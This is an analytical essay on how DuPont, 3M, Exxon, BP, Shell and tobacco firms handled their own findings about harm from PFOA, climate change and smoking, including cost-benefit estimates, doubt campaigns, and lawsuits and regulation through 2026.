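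*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026), a law review article based on DuPont's internal documents, reports that the company's Washington Works plant on the Ohio River had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA by 2003. The plant released it through outflow pipes, smokestacks and waste trucked to landfills.

### What the companies found

Those documents became public because of a lawsuit over dead cattle. The Tennants, a farming family whose herd drank from a creek near a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1998, and their lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained its files. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, analyzed 39 of the documents, dating from 1961 to 2006, and compared them with the published science. Together the two studies give this record of DuPont's findings:

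- In 1961 its chief toxicologist reported that the agents used to make Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and advised handling them "with extreme care".
- By 1970 its laboratory had found PFOA "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested".
- In 1979 two dogs died within two days of a single dose. By then the company also knew that PFOA builds up in the body.
- In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant, and the samples contained PFOA.
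- In 1988 it learned that PFOA causes cancer in animals and might do so in people.

In 1978 a DuPont doctor found raised liver enzymes nearly four times as often in employees who worked near Teflon production as in other employees. DuPont sent the tests to two laboratories, which defined the normal range differently. It adopted the more permissive range and judged that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem.

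In 1981, 3M told DuPont that PFOA had caused eye defects in the fetuses of rats. DuPont then looked at seven or eight recent births (accounts differ) among its exposed workers and found that two of the babies had defects of the eye or nostril. So few births could not establish a cause, but the resemblance to the defects in rats was alarming, and DuPont moved women out of the PFOA unit. It told employees that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont", using another name for PFOA.

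DuPont didn't report the births or the contaminated water to the EPA, although the Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to report information about substantial risks. The agency took action in 2004, and DuPont settled the following year for $16.5 million. Gaber and colleagues put this at less than 2% of the company's annual revenue from products that depended on PFOA.

They also conclude that the companies influenced PFAS science more through "the production of silence" than by manufacturing doubt. Their small sample of documents came from a lawyer who was suing DuPont, so it can't show how typical the documents were. The silence was also incomplete. 3M's medical director published a study in 1980 showing that fluorine compounds persisted in workers' blood, and outside researchers reported liver damage in animals later that decade. But the births and the water samples, the findings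 the neighbors most needed, stayed secret. A doubt campaign would have served little purpose while hardly anyone outside the two companies had heard of PFOA.

### The 1984 decision

In May 1984, after the water samples came back, the heads of DuPont's nine business units met at headquarters with legal and scientific staff. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it but install equipment to destroy the emissions, or keep using it as before. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments favored stopping. They decided to continue without the equipment, and production later more than doubled.

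Shapira and Zingales ask whether this was a mistake from the shareholders' point of view. They estimate what each option was worth in 1984, discounting later sums because money received or paid in the future is worth less today.

| Item | Value in 1984 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA | $760 million to $1.5 billion | $100–200 million a year until 2013, growing with inflation |
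| Incinerator for the emissions | $18.8 million | $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run |
| Legal penalties | About $100 million | Just over $1.1 billion paid between 1997 and 2017, discounted at 9.8% a year |
| Harm to health | $369 million | Six diseases among 70,000 neighbors; $3.6 million for each life lost |

The incinerator was clearly worth building for society as a whole, because it cost about a twentieth as much as the harm. The estimate of harm is conservative because it leaves out environmental damage, harm to people elsewhere, and the reduced quality of life of those who fell ill.

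For DuPont, the comparison was between the cost of the incinerator and the penalties, multiplied by the chance of having to pay them. The company breaks even when:

chance of being caught × $100 million = $18.8 million

So polluting paid if managers put the chance of penalties below about 19%. This assumes that they cared only about long-run shareholder value, were neutral toward risk, ignored reputational damage and correctly foresaw the size of the penalties. It also assumes that the incinerator would have prevented all the penalties, which overstates its benefit because the plant had already been releasing PFOA for more than 30 years.

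The result depends mostly on the delay before DuPont paid. At 9.8% a year, a dollar paid 33 years later is worth less than five cents, so the $670 million that DuPont paid in 2017 to settle about 3,500 lawsuits counts for only about $31 million in 1984. Later payments therefore change the calculation little. A further $2 billion paid in 2026 would add about $39 million to the penalties and lower the break-even chance to around 14%. The incinerator's cost matters about as much. The $18.8 million figure is roughly the cost of running it forever. If DuPont had run it only until it gave up PFOA in 2013, the cost would have been about $15 million and the break-even chance 15%.

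Companies apparently often failed to report chemical risks and seldom got caught. The best evidence is an amnesty that the EPA offered such companies in 1991. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

Shapira and Zingales also point to four strokes of luck in the case against DuPont. Through a family connection, the Tennants found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's lawyers wrote candid emails without realizing that plaintiffs could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. And Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, which produced the evidence linking PFOA to disease. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

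This argument is weaker than the one from the amnesty. Any series of events looks improbable in hindsight if you list enough of the steps, and DuPont could have been caught in other ways. Some of the penalties also didn't require all four events. For example, the EPA had settled with the company years before the health study produced its results.

The calculation shows that polluting could have been profitable, but not that anyone at the meeting did this calculation. A memo of the meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". Shapira and Zingales say that the memo omitted key findings, but they acknowledge that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people. The executives may well have believed the memo. But the assurances they heard covered only employees' exposure, for which DuPont had set strict limits,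 and the memo does not discuss a safe level for the neighbors.

DuPont later set a community guideline of one part per billion. When it detected higher levels, it raised the guideline to 150. In 1991 it refused to pay for more research, saying it would "do the study after we are sued", so the remaining uncertainty was by then partly its own choice.

### Who bore the loss

The people living around the plant bore most of the harm. In 2012 an independent panel of scientists, set up under a class-action settlement, linked PFOA to kidney and testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. The 2017 settlement averaged about $190,000 per plaintiff. Even counting every penalty through 2017, DuPont paid for about a quarter of the estimated harm, in 1984 terms.

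DuPont's leaders in 1984 lost almost nothing. By 2003, when PFOA first drew serious media attention, 19 of the 29 directors had died or retired from professional life. Shapira and Zingales searched the press coverage and found no mention of the executives who had made the decision. Richard Heckert, the chairman who announced the CFC phase-out, had been vice chairman in 1984, though nothing in the documents ties him to the PFOA decision. *The Wall Street Journal* praised him in its obituary for ending production of chemicals that threatened the ozone layer.

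### 3M's withdrawal

On May 16, 2000, 3M announced it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals, including PFOA. 3M (2000) said the decision anticipated "increasing attention" to how companies use and manage persistent materials. Textile World's *3M Phasing Out Chemical In Scotchgard®* reported that Charles Reich, an executive vice president, insisted the products were safe and attributed the decision to "principles of responsible environmental management".

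The EPA gave a less flattering account. Its statement, which appears in EHS Today's *3M To Phase Out Chemicals Used in Scotchgard Line*, said that the withdrawal followed negotiations with the agency, and that 3M's own data indicated that the chemicals accumulate in human and animal tissue and could pose a long-term risk. Shapira and Zingales go further, saying that 3M acted only because an employee had reported concerns to the regulator. Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, also looks beyond 3M's stated motive to the reporting law and the threat of product liability.

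3M was both disclosing what it knew and responding to pressure. It gave the EPA usable data and gave up a business it had run for about 40 years, but it had long known about parts of the problem. A 2026 review, *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, reports that 3M researchers found PFOS and PFOA in fish in the 1970s. In 1978, 3M ended a study of PFOS in monkeys after 20 days because all the exposed animals had died. In 1980 it shared a communications memo with DuPont that compared PFOA's toxicity to that of table salt, and in 1986 it privately warned DuPont to burn its PFOA waste or send it to a commercial landfill.

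3M could also afford to leave. The products brought in about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in sales, the same share that CFCs had contributed at DuPont. 3M expected the withdrawal to cost $200 million, and its shares rose on the day of the announcement, as edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons* reported. In 2002 the EPA issued two rules to limit the use of PFOS and similar chemicals. The rules cost 3M little because it had already chosen to leave.

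When 3M withdrew, DuPont lost its supplier and responded by making PFOA itself. A binding rule could have prevented this in a way that one company's voluntary withdrawal could not. But 3M's announcement did expose DuPont, because it led Bilott to suspect that PFOA had killed the Tennants' cattle.

DuPont's behavior changed once outsiders had the evidence. In 2003 a consulting firm, the Weinberg Group, offered to arrange for papers "dispelling the alleged nexus" between PFOA and birth defects, and to hire leading experts so that they could not testify for plaintiffs. This was a plan to create doubt, though the proposal alone doesn't prove that DuPont carried it out. In 2006 a DuPont vice president emailed the EPA asking it to declare Teflon products safe and say that PFOA had no known effects on human health.

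### Lawsuits and regulation up to 2026

3M still faced lawsuits after coming forward in 2000. In 2023 it agreed to pay public water systems $12.5 billion (FireRescue1, *3M settles firefighting foam lawsuits for over $7 billion*, 2026). In November 2026 it agreed to pay up to $7.35 billion more to as many as 120,000 people who say that PFAS made them ill (Boone, *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion to settle 'forever chemical'*, 2026). 3M admitted no liability, and it can cancel the deal if too few plaintiffs accept.

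These two settlements together come to about 60 times the annual sales of the products 3M gave up in 2000. Delay still helps the company. It will spread the new payments over nine years, which reduces their present value to $5.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *3M Agrees to a $7.35 Billion PFAS Injury Settlement Over Nine Years* (2026).

DuPont transferred its PFOA business to Chemours in the 2015 spin-off, and afterward referred reporters' questions about the lawsuits to the new company. Chemours, which has lobbied for strict limits on HFCs, now faces much of the cost of PFAS. In June 2026 it agreed to pay $450 million in the first PFAS settlement with the federal government, according to CBS News' *Chemours to pay $450 million in first federal settlement over PFAS*. In September Chemours, DuPont and another DuPont spinoff, Corteva, settled with North Carolina. Claims Journal's *Chemours,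 DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M* (2026) puts the amount at $455 million, while Law360's *DuPont, Spinoffs Ink Historic $590M PFAS Deal In NC* gives a total of $590 million.

Regulation came much later than the lawsuits. The Toxic Substances Control Act, which DuPont had helped to shape, exempted chemicals already on the market in 1976 unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and the companies held most of that evidence for PFOA. Congress did not require the agency to review existing chemicals systematically until 2016. In 2024 the EPA limited PFOA in public drinking water, but not in private wells, to four parts per trillion, which is 250 times stricter than DuPont's original guideline for the community.

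The same year, the EPA designated PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which can make polluters pay for cleanup. Industry groups challenged the designation, but a federal appeals court rejected their arguments in August 2026, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules* reported.

But the EPA has also proposed relaxing some of its rules. In May 2026 it proposed giving water systems two more years, until 2031, to meet the PFOA and PFOS limits, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. It also proposed rescinding the limits on several other PFAS, including HFPO-DA, better known as GenX, which replaced PFOA in Teflon production. In October, the EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) page still listed the longer deadline as a proposal.

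### How PFOA differed from CFCs

DuPont had far more to lose by giving up PFOA than by giving up CFCs. At early-1980s profit margins, its CFC sales would have earned about $18 million a year after tax. Managers thought replacing PFOA would put $100–200 million in annual profits at risk, and they had no substitute ready. GenX did not replace PFOA until about 2013, and scientists have not yet settled GenX's long-term health effects.

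DuPont kept using PFOA because it had no substitute, but that does not explain why it refused to spend about $1 million a year on an incinerator. Liability is part of the explanation. PFOA from Washington Works, unlike DuPont's CFCs, had harmed people whom a court could identify, which gave DuPont a reason both to reduce its emissions and to hide them. Hiding them was cheaper as long as victims could not discover what had made them ill. Shapira and Zingales warn that larger penalties could therefore increase this secrecy.

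PFOA also drew much less public attention than the ozone hole, which threatened everyone and was front-page news. PFOA seemed to affect only a few communities along the Ohio River, where DuPont was a dominant employer and advertiser. Local journalists avoided the story, and the Tennants' church shunned them. Without public pressure, DuPont had little reason to fear a strict rule, so it had no reason to support a milder one.

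The most important difference between the CFC and PFOA cases was probably who held the evidence. The evidence against CFCs was largely public, so DuPont could dispute the danger but not conceal it. With PFOA, DuPont and 3M had the toxicity studies, the workers' medical records and the water samples. Even researchers interested in PFOA lacked basic materials, because until at least 1990 nobody sold the radioactively labeled PFOA they needed to track the chemical through the body.

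## Exxon, BP and Shell on climate change

The evidence on global warming was mostly public, as it had been for CFCs, but the oil companies had far more to lose than DuPont did. Nearly everything Exxon sold was oil, gas or something made from them. Yet in the late 1990s BP and Shell, which had similar knowledge and products, accepted that the risk justified action, while Exxon went on disputing the science.

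### Exxon's research program

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. The next year a colleague, Henry Shaw, argued in a memo that Exxon needed its own scientific team that could "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". Exxon's researchers also expected that credible work would give the company a voice in any debate over regulation.

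From 1979 to 1982 Exxon used a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea, hoping to learn how much of the gas the oceans absorb. It then moved to computer modeling, often with university scientists, and published much of the work. A 1982 briefing on the greenhouse effect, which Exxon marked as proprietary, circulated widely among its managers and included a forecast of future temperatures.

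### How accurate the projections were

To test these forecasts, Supran and colleagues reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications. They found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, and the other four were outside projections those scientists reproduced in their reports.

The first test was whether each projection agreed with the warming that followed, within the margins of error. Ten of the 16 did. Some graphs contained several projections for different levels of emissions, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 out of 12. The study's headline range of 63–83% comes from these two counts.

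A forecast can also fail because people burn more or less fuel than the forecaster assumed, even if the climate model is good. The second test corrects for this by comparing the warming with the change in radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square meter, so the result is the warming that a doubling implies. On this test, 12 of the 16 projections agreed with observations.

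The third measure, a skill score, compares a projection's error with the error of assuming that temperatures would not change at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of assuming no change)

Suppose a model projects warming of 0.15°C per decade and the world warms by 0.20°C. The model's error is a quarter of the error from assuming no warming, so its skill score is 75%. Exxon's best projection, which the company's Brian Flannery published with an academic colleague in 1985, scored 99%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

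| Measure | ExxonMobil's projections | Independent projections |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C (± 0.04) | 0.19°C (± 0.03) |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |
| Uncertainty in the projections | ± 21% | ± 16% |

Company scientists estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the UN's climate panel announced that it had detected a human influence on the climate.

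Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but climate scientists already used the same method to grade academic models, and anyone can check the data. The study gives no sign that Exxon's scientists had discovered something others had missed, and the company had no equivalent of DuPont's secret water samples.

### What the company told the public

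Exxon's public statements were much less certain than its research. A 1988 internal memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were too poor to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference in warming would be 1.3°C.

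In 2017, Supran and Oreskes measured how research papers differed from newspaper advertisements. Few people outside the field read the papers, while the advertisements were aimed at the general public. Some advertisements included a political conclusion. Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" in one it ran in October 1997, weeks before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on emissions.

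When journalists first published the internal documents in 2015, ExxonMobil called the allegations "deliberately cherry-picked" and told people to read the documents for themselves. Supran and Oreskes replied in an opinion article, Harvard University's *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*, that they had done so. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Criticized ICN Stories Publicly, But Privately, Didn't Dispute The Findings*, documents that Congress later obtained show that company officials did not privately contest the substance of the reporting.

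A company spokesman, Alan Jeffers, also said it was "not a credible thesis" that Exxon had definitive knowledge before the world's scientists did, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pressure on Exxon Over Climate Change Intensifies With New Documents*. He was right about that, but Supran and colleagues instead accuse Exxon of knowing what other scientists knew and telling the public something else.

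ExxonMobil's best objection was that the 2017 study had compared Exxon's research with Mobil's advertisements. Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered it with more documents in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*. They found that Mobil had also taken part in mainstream climate research while its advertisements challenged that research, that Exxon had promoted doubt before the merger, and that the merged company continued to do so.

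Senior executives' private beliefs are harder to establish. Michigan Public's *Exxon minimized climate change internally after conceding that fossil fuels cause it* (2023) describes documents from Tillerson's years as chief executive, 2006 to 2016, in which executives still questioned the dangers of climate change among themselves. Some of the company's public doubt may therefore have been sincere, which would mean that its leaders had discounted decades of work by their own scientists.

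### The Global Climate Coalition

The industry did much of its campaigning through the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group that American companies and trade associations formed in 1989. Its members came from the oil, coal, car, chemical and electricity industries, and Exxon, Mobil, BP, Shell and DuPont all belonged at some point. The coalition opposed mandatory limits on emissions, arguing that they would damage the economy and that the science was unsettled, much as tobacco companies had argued about research on smoking.

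In 1995 the coalition's scientific advisers drafted a guide for members which stated that the basis of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied". The draft also reviewed the arguments of climate skeptics and judged them unconvincing. Andrew Revkin reported in *Industry Ignored Its Scientists on Climate* (*The New York Times*, 2009) that the coalition removed this review before approving the guide. The coalition continued to tell the public that scientists did not understand the role of greenhouse gases well. This fits the definition of a doubt campaign better than anything DuPont did over CFCs, because the coalition withheld its own advisers' written assessment of the skeptics' case.

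Some of its other arguments were ordinary lobbying. In 1997 the coalition's allies spent millions of dollars on advertisements complaining that the Kyoto agreement would exempt developing countries such as China and India. The complaint was true and reasonable for an affected industry to make. DuPont had made a similar case against limiting CFCs in the United States alone. The Senate voted 95–0 that July against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the economy.

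President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. According to State Department notes prepared for a meeting with the coalition that June, he did so partly because of its input. The coalition closed the next year, saying it had achieved its purpose.

### Why BP and Shell broke away

By then the coalition had lost many of its best-known members. BP had already left by May 1997, DuPont left around the same time, and Shell followed in 1998. In a speech at Stanford University that May, BP's chief executive, John Browne, said the time to consider climate policy was "when the possibility" of a link to greenhouse gases "cannot be discounted", not when the link was proven. That October, Raymond told an oil industry conference in Beijing that waiting 20 years to act would make little difference to temperatures in the middle of the 21st century.

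Research cannot explain the split, because Shell had known about the problem since at least the 1980s and by 1997 every oil company could read the UN panel's reports. David Levy and Ans Kolk compared Exxon and Texaco with BP and Shell in *Strategic Responses to Global Climate Change* (2002), and put more weight on where the companies were based and what had happened to them.

At first, the companies' positions depended mostly on politics at home. European governments broadly accepted the need for limits on emissions, and the European Commission had proposed a carbon tax in 1992. BP and Shell could expect regulation whatever they said, and gained more from helping to design the rules than from attacking the science. Exxon, by contrast, faced a US Senate that had just voted unanimously against the kind of treaty being negotiated. All three companies sold the same products in many of the same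 countries, yet each acted as though its home government's policy would prevail.

Past experience had the same effect. Exxon had lost money on solar power and synthetic fuels when oil prices fell in the 1980s, so its managers distrusted forecasts of a shift away from oil. In 1995 Shell faced boycotts in Europe over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform, and worldwide criticism after Nigeria's government executed Ken Saro-Wiwa, who had campaigned against oil pollution. Shell's managers therefore had reason to fear another public backlash.

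Gas holdings are a weaker explanation. A power plant burning gas emits about half as much carbon dioxide as one burning coal, so limits on carbon could raise demand for gas at coal's expense. BP and Shell therefore had a partial substitute to sell and a competitor, coal, that would face higher costs. But Exxon was also one of the world's largest gas producers, and the same incentive did not change its position.

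The companies' internal organization may matter more in explaining what risk research does. Exxon was highly centralized and had climate scientists on staff, including Flannery, who took part in the UN panel's work. BP and Shell relied more on outside experts. Levy and Kolk's work suggests that Exxon was more willing to challenge the consensus because its own scientists equipped it to argue about the details. At DuPont, McFarland's expertise had the opposite effect. In-house scientists may make a company more confident in whatever position its leaders already find tolerable.

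BP and Shell did less than their speeches implied. Each promised to cut emissions from its own operations to 10% below the 1990 level, BP by 2010 and Shell by 2002. These voluntary commitments excluded emissions from the fuel customers burned, which make up most of the emissions from oil and gas. BP left the campaign to cast doubt on climate science and ran an internal system for trading emissions permits, but Browne did not endorse any particular binding limit in his speech.

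### How far BP and Shell retreated

Levy and Kolk expected the companies to converge in their positions because they competed in one global industry and watched each other closely. They eventually did, though largely on Exxon's strategy. Shell stopped investing in new wind and solar projects in 2009, and BP closed its solar business in 2011. Both tried again around 2020, when BP pledged to cut its oil and gas production by 40% within ten years and Shell said its oil production had already peaked.

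Oil and gas prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and shareholders complained that the European companies were earning less than their American rivals. BP reduced its target to 25% in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025, when it raised oil and gas spending to about $10 billion a year and cut more than $5 billion a year from its planned low-carbon spending. In January 2026 it told investors to expect write-downs of $4–5 billion, mostly on its low-carbon businesses. In 2023 Shell dropped its plan to reduce oil production, and in 2024 it weakened its target for emissions per unit of energy sold.

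Climate science had not changed in the companies' favor. Renewable energy could replace their products, but it earned BP and Shell lower returns, and they had no special advantage in producing it. DuPont could expect to sell a scarce chemical at several times the price of CFCs, whereas an oil company that builds a wind farm sells the same electricity as the electric utilities it competes with.

### ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax

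ExxonMobil's public position changed as well. Tillerson endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009, and in 2017 the company became a founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, as did BP and Shell. The council promoted a plan by two former Republican secretaries of state, James Baker and George Shultz, to tax carbon at $40 a ton and return the money to households. In 2018 ExxonMobil pledged $1 million to a campaign for the plan.

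In May 2021 reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism unit, posed as recruiters and secretly recorded Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. Channel 4 News broadcast the recording that June. McCoy said the company knew that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, but that supporting one "gives us a talking point". He also acknowledged that ExxonMobil had fought "some of the science" and joined "shadow groups" to oppose early efforts on climate.

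Darren Woods, the chief executive, replied that the comments did not represent the company's position, and McCoy apologized. McCoy thought he was being interviewed for a job and may have exaggerated his own shrewdness, so the recording is weak evidence of what Woods believed. The council suspended ExxonMobil that August.

McCoy's reasoning is sound, whoever at the company shared it. The cost of endorsing a rule depends on how much the endorsement raises the chance of its passing:

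expected cost of support = increase in the chance of passage × cost of the rule

Suppose a carbon tax would cost a company $2 billion a year. If the company's support raises the tax's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost of that support is $2 million a year, a small amount to pay for an answer to any question about its climate policy. If its support raises the chance by 10 percentage points, the expected cost is $200 million a year. Supporting the tax is therefore much stronger evidence of commitment when the vote is close.

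Supporting one rule can also help a company defeat another. When Tillerson endorsed a carbon tax, Congress was preparing the cap-and-trade bill that Kennard later studied, which had a real chance of becoming law. Many economists preferred a tax, so ExxonMobil's position was respectable, but it let the company favor climate policy in general while opposing the only major climate bill that was advancing.

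The Baker–Shultz plan also appealed to ExxonMobil because its original version would have replaced much of the EPA's carbon regulation and ended lawsuits against companies over past emissions. The council dropped the provision on lawsuits in 2019. ExxonMobil stood to gain very valuable legal protection if the original version passed, and to lose almost nothing if the plan failed.

BP has faced a harder test because it had to take a position on rules that might actually take effect. It had long supported putting a price on carbon, but in 2018 it spent about $13 million to defeat a ballot measure that would have imposed a carbon fee in Washington State. BP said the measure was badly designed because it exempted several large polluters. Voters rejected it. In 2021 BP supported a cap-and-trade law in the same state, which passed. That support makes BP's objection to the 2018 measure more believable,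 though the law also gave some industries free emissions permits. Supporting the law, which applied only to Washington, is the closest any of these companies came to backing regulation in the full sense.

### Climate deception lawsuits in 2026

State and local governments across the United States are suing oil companies for misleading the public about climate change. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, in 2018. The suit claims that the companies knowingly concealed the environmental dangers of their activities, according to CU Boulder Today's *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS. What's at stake?* (2026). The US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on October 5, 2026, and a ruling is due before the summer of 2027. Kusnetz's *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (2026) reports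 that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the ruling.

The dispute is about preemption, the principle that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The companies, with the Trump administration's support, argue that Boulder is really trying to regulate emissions that cross state borders, which only federal law can do. Boulder's lawyer answered that the case is "about deception and about producers". Drugmand (2026) reports in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that several justices doubted the companies' broadest constitutional argument, while Justice Kavanaugh pointed to a "wall of precedents" against Boulder. The court could decide that it took the case too early and send it back to Colorado.

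Lower courts have divided on the same point. In March 2026 Maryland's highest court dismissed suits by Baltimore, Annapolis and Anne Arundel County. Jones Day's *Maryland Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal of State Climate Change Suits* (2026) notes that it was the first state supreme court to dismiss such claims completely. The supreme courts of Hawaii and Colorado had let similar cases proceed. On November 2 an Oregon judge allowed nearly all of a $51 billion suit over the 2021 heat wave and other harms. Multnomah County (2026), the plaintiff, quotes the judge's reasoning that the core of the claims is the alleged misrepresentations and failures to warn rather than the emissions.

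ExxonMobil says that "climate policy shouldn't be set through fragmented state‑court actions", Fortune (2026) reported. This argument would be stronger if there were a federal policy for the state suits to disrupt. The EPA recently disavowed its authority to regulate greenhouse gases, so a win for the companies could leave them facing neither federal limits nor state lawsuits. The industry is also seeking protection outside the courts. Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to shield fossil fuel companies from climate suits, and the federal government has sued states to stop their cases. Judges dismissed its suits against Hawaii and Michigan, but it filed another against Minnesota in May, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026).

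ExxonMobil has won cases about what it told investors. A New York judge rejected the state's claim that the company had misled shareholders about how it accounted for future carbon costs, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. In May 2026, a Texas jury took less than four hours to clear it in a $3 billion shareholder suit that included similar claims, according to *ExxonMobil Wins Complete Defense Verdict in Rare Securities Class Action Jury Trial* (2026), published by the company's law firm, Paul, Weiss. Neither decision settles whether ExxonMobil deceived the public, which is a different claim under different laws.

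Plaintiffs who accuse a company of deception have to show a gap between what it knew and what it said, so the company's own research becomes part of the case against it. A company could narrow that gap by telling the public what its scientists had found, or by not doing the research at all. BP and Shell changed their public position earlier than Exxon, but the Maryland plaintiffs sued them too. Massachusetts sued ExxonMobil in 2019. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general filed previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations in October 2026.

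## Tobacco companies and Philip Morris's later support for regulation

American cigarette companies realized early that plaintiffs could use a company's own research against it, and for decades they let lawyers decide what their scientists studied and published. But in 2000 Philip Morris, the largest of them, began asking Congress to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes. Congress gave the FDA that authority in 2009. Tobacco scientists had been writing about the cancer risk since the early 1950s, so new evidence doesn't explain Philip Morris's reversal.

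### What company scientists knew

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 papers on smoking and cancer and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer. Three years later his colleague Alan Rodgman, who had been isolating potentially cancer-causing hydrocarbons from the smoke of Camel cigarettes, wrote that the company needed a way to remove them. By 1962 Rodgman was calling the evidence against smoking "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". He added that Reynolds had left much of its data unpublished because the data concerned carcinogens or material the company might patent.

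Other companies had similar information. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco visited leading researchers in the United States and Canada, inside and outside the industry, and reported that all but one believed smoking causes lung cancer.

When some of these documents came out in a lawsuit, a spokesman for Philip Morris and Lorillard said the writers were only describing what critics claimed, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. That is a fair reading of a 1946 Lorillard letter that mentioned a theory about cancer, but not of what Rodgman wrote, because he was reporting on his own laboratory's results.

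Outside scientists had already published most of what the companies knew about cancer, but the companies were sometimes ahead on nicotine. In 1977 William Dunn, who ran psychological research at Philip Morris, approved a study of whether nicotine is addictive. SourceWatch's *Proposed Study by Levy* describes his memo, in which he warned that if nicotine gave results like those for morphine and caffeine, "we will want to bury it".

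### The "Frank Statement"

On December 15, 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies linking smoking to lung cancer had made them fear for the industry's survival, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded them that they would do better to support science than to shun it. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from the Empire State Building, one floor below its own offices, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

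The committee introduced itself on January 4, 1954, with a full-page advertisement titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". *TIRC Announced*, a document in the industry's archives, estimates the advertisement's audience at 43 million Americans. The companies said there was no proof that smoking caused cancer, promised to pay for research into the question, and described people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". George Weissman, a Philip Morris vice president, said the same year that if the company knew it was selling something harmful, "we would stop business tomorrow". As with DuPont's 1975 pledge on CFCs, nobody specified what evidence would be enough to establish harm.

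Some of this may have been sincere. A lawyer for the industry later recalled that many officials in 1953 expected the cancer claims to be disproved. But the research program was badly designed to test those claims. Clarence Cook Little, who chaired its scientific board, testified in 1960 that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke was carcinogenic. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists the program funded said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

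As long as the companies were paying respectable scientists to investigate, they could say that the health risks of smoking were still an open question. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described the strategy of the previous 20 years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The oil industry later ran a similar doubt campaign on climate change.

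It's hard to say how much the campaign slowed public understanding. In January 1954, 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and by 1999 the figure was 92%. In 1998, Philip Morris's chairman, Geoffrey Bible, still said he didn't know whether anyone had died from smoking.

### How lawyers came to control research

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in March 1954, two months after the "Frank Statement", and any internal study could then become evidence against the companies.

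From 1964 a Committee of Counsel, made up of the companies' top lawyers, took over the search for outside scientists who would do research and testify for the industry, as Taylor recounts in *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform*. In 1970 David Hardy, an outside lawyer, wrote to Brown & Williamson about the legal risk from staff comments suggesting that employees believed smoking was harmful.

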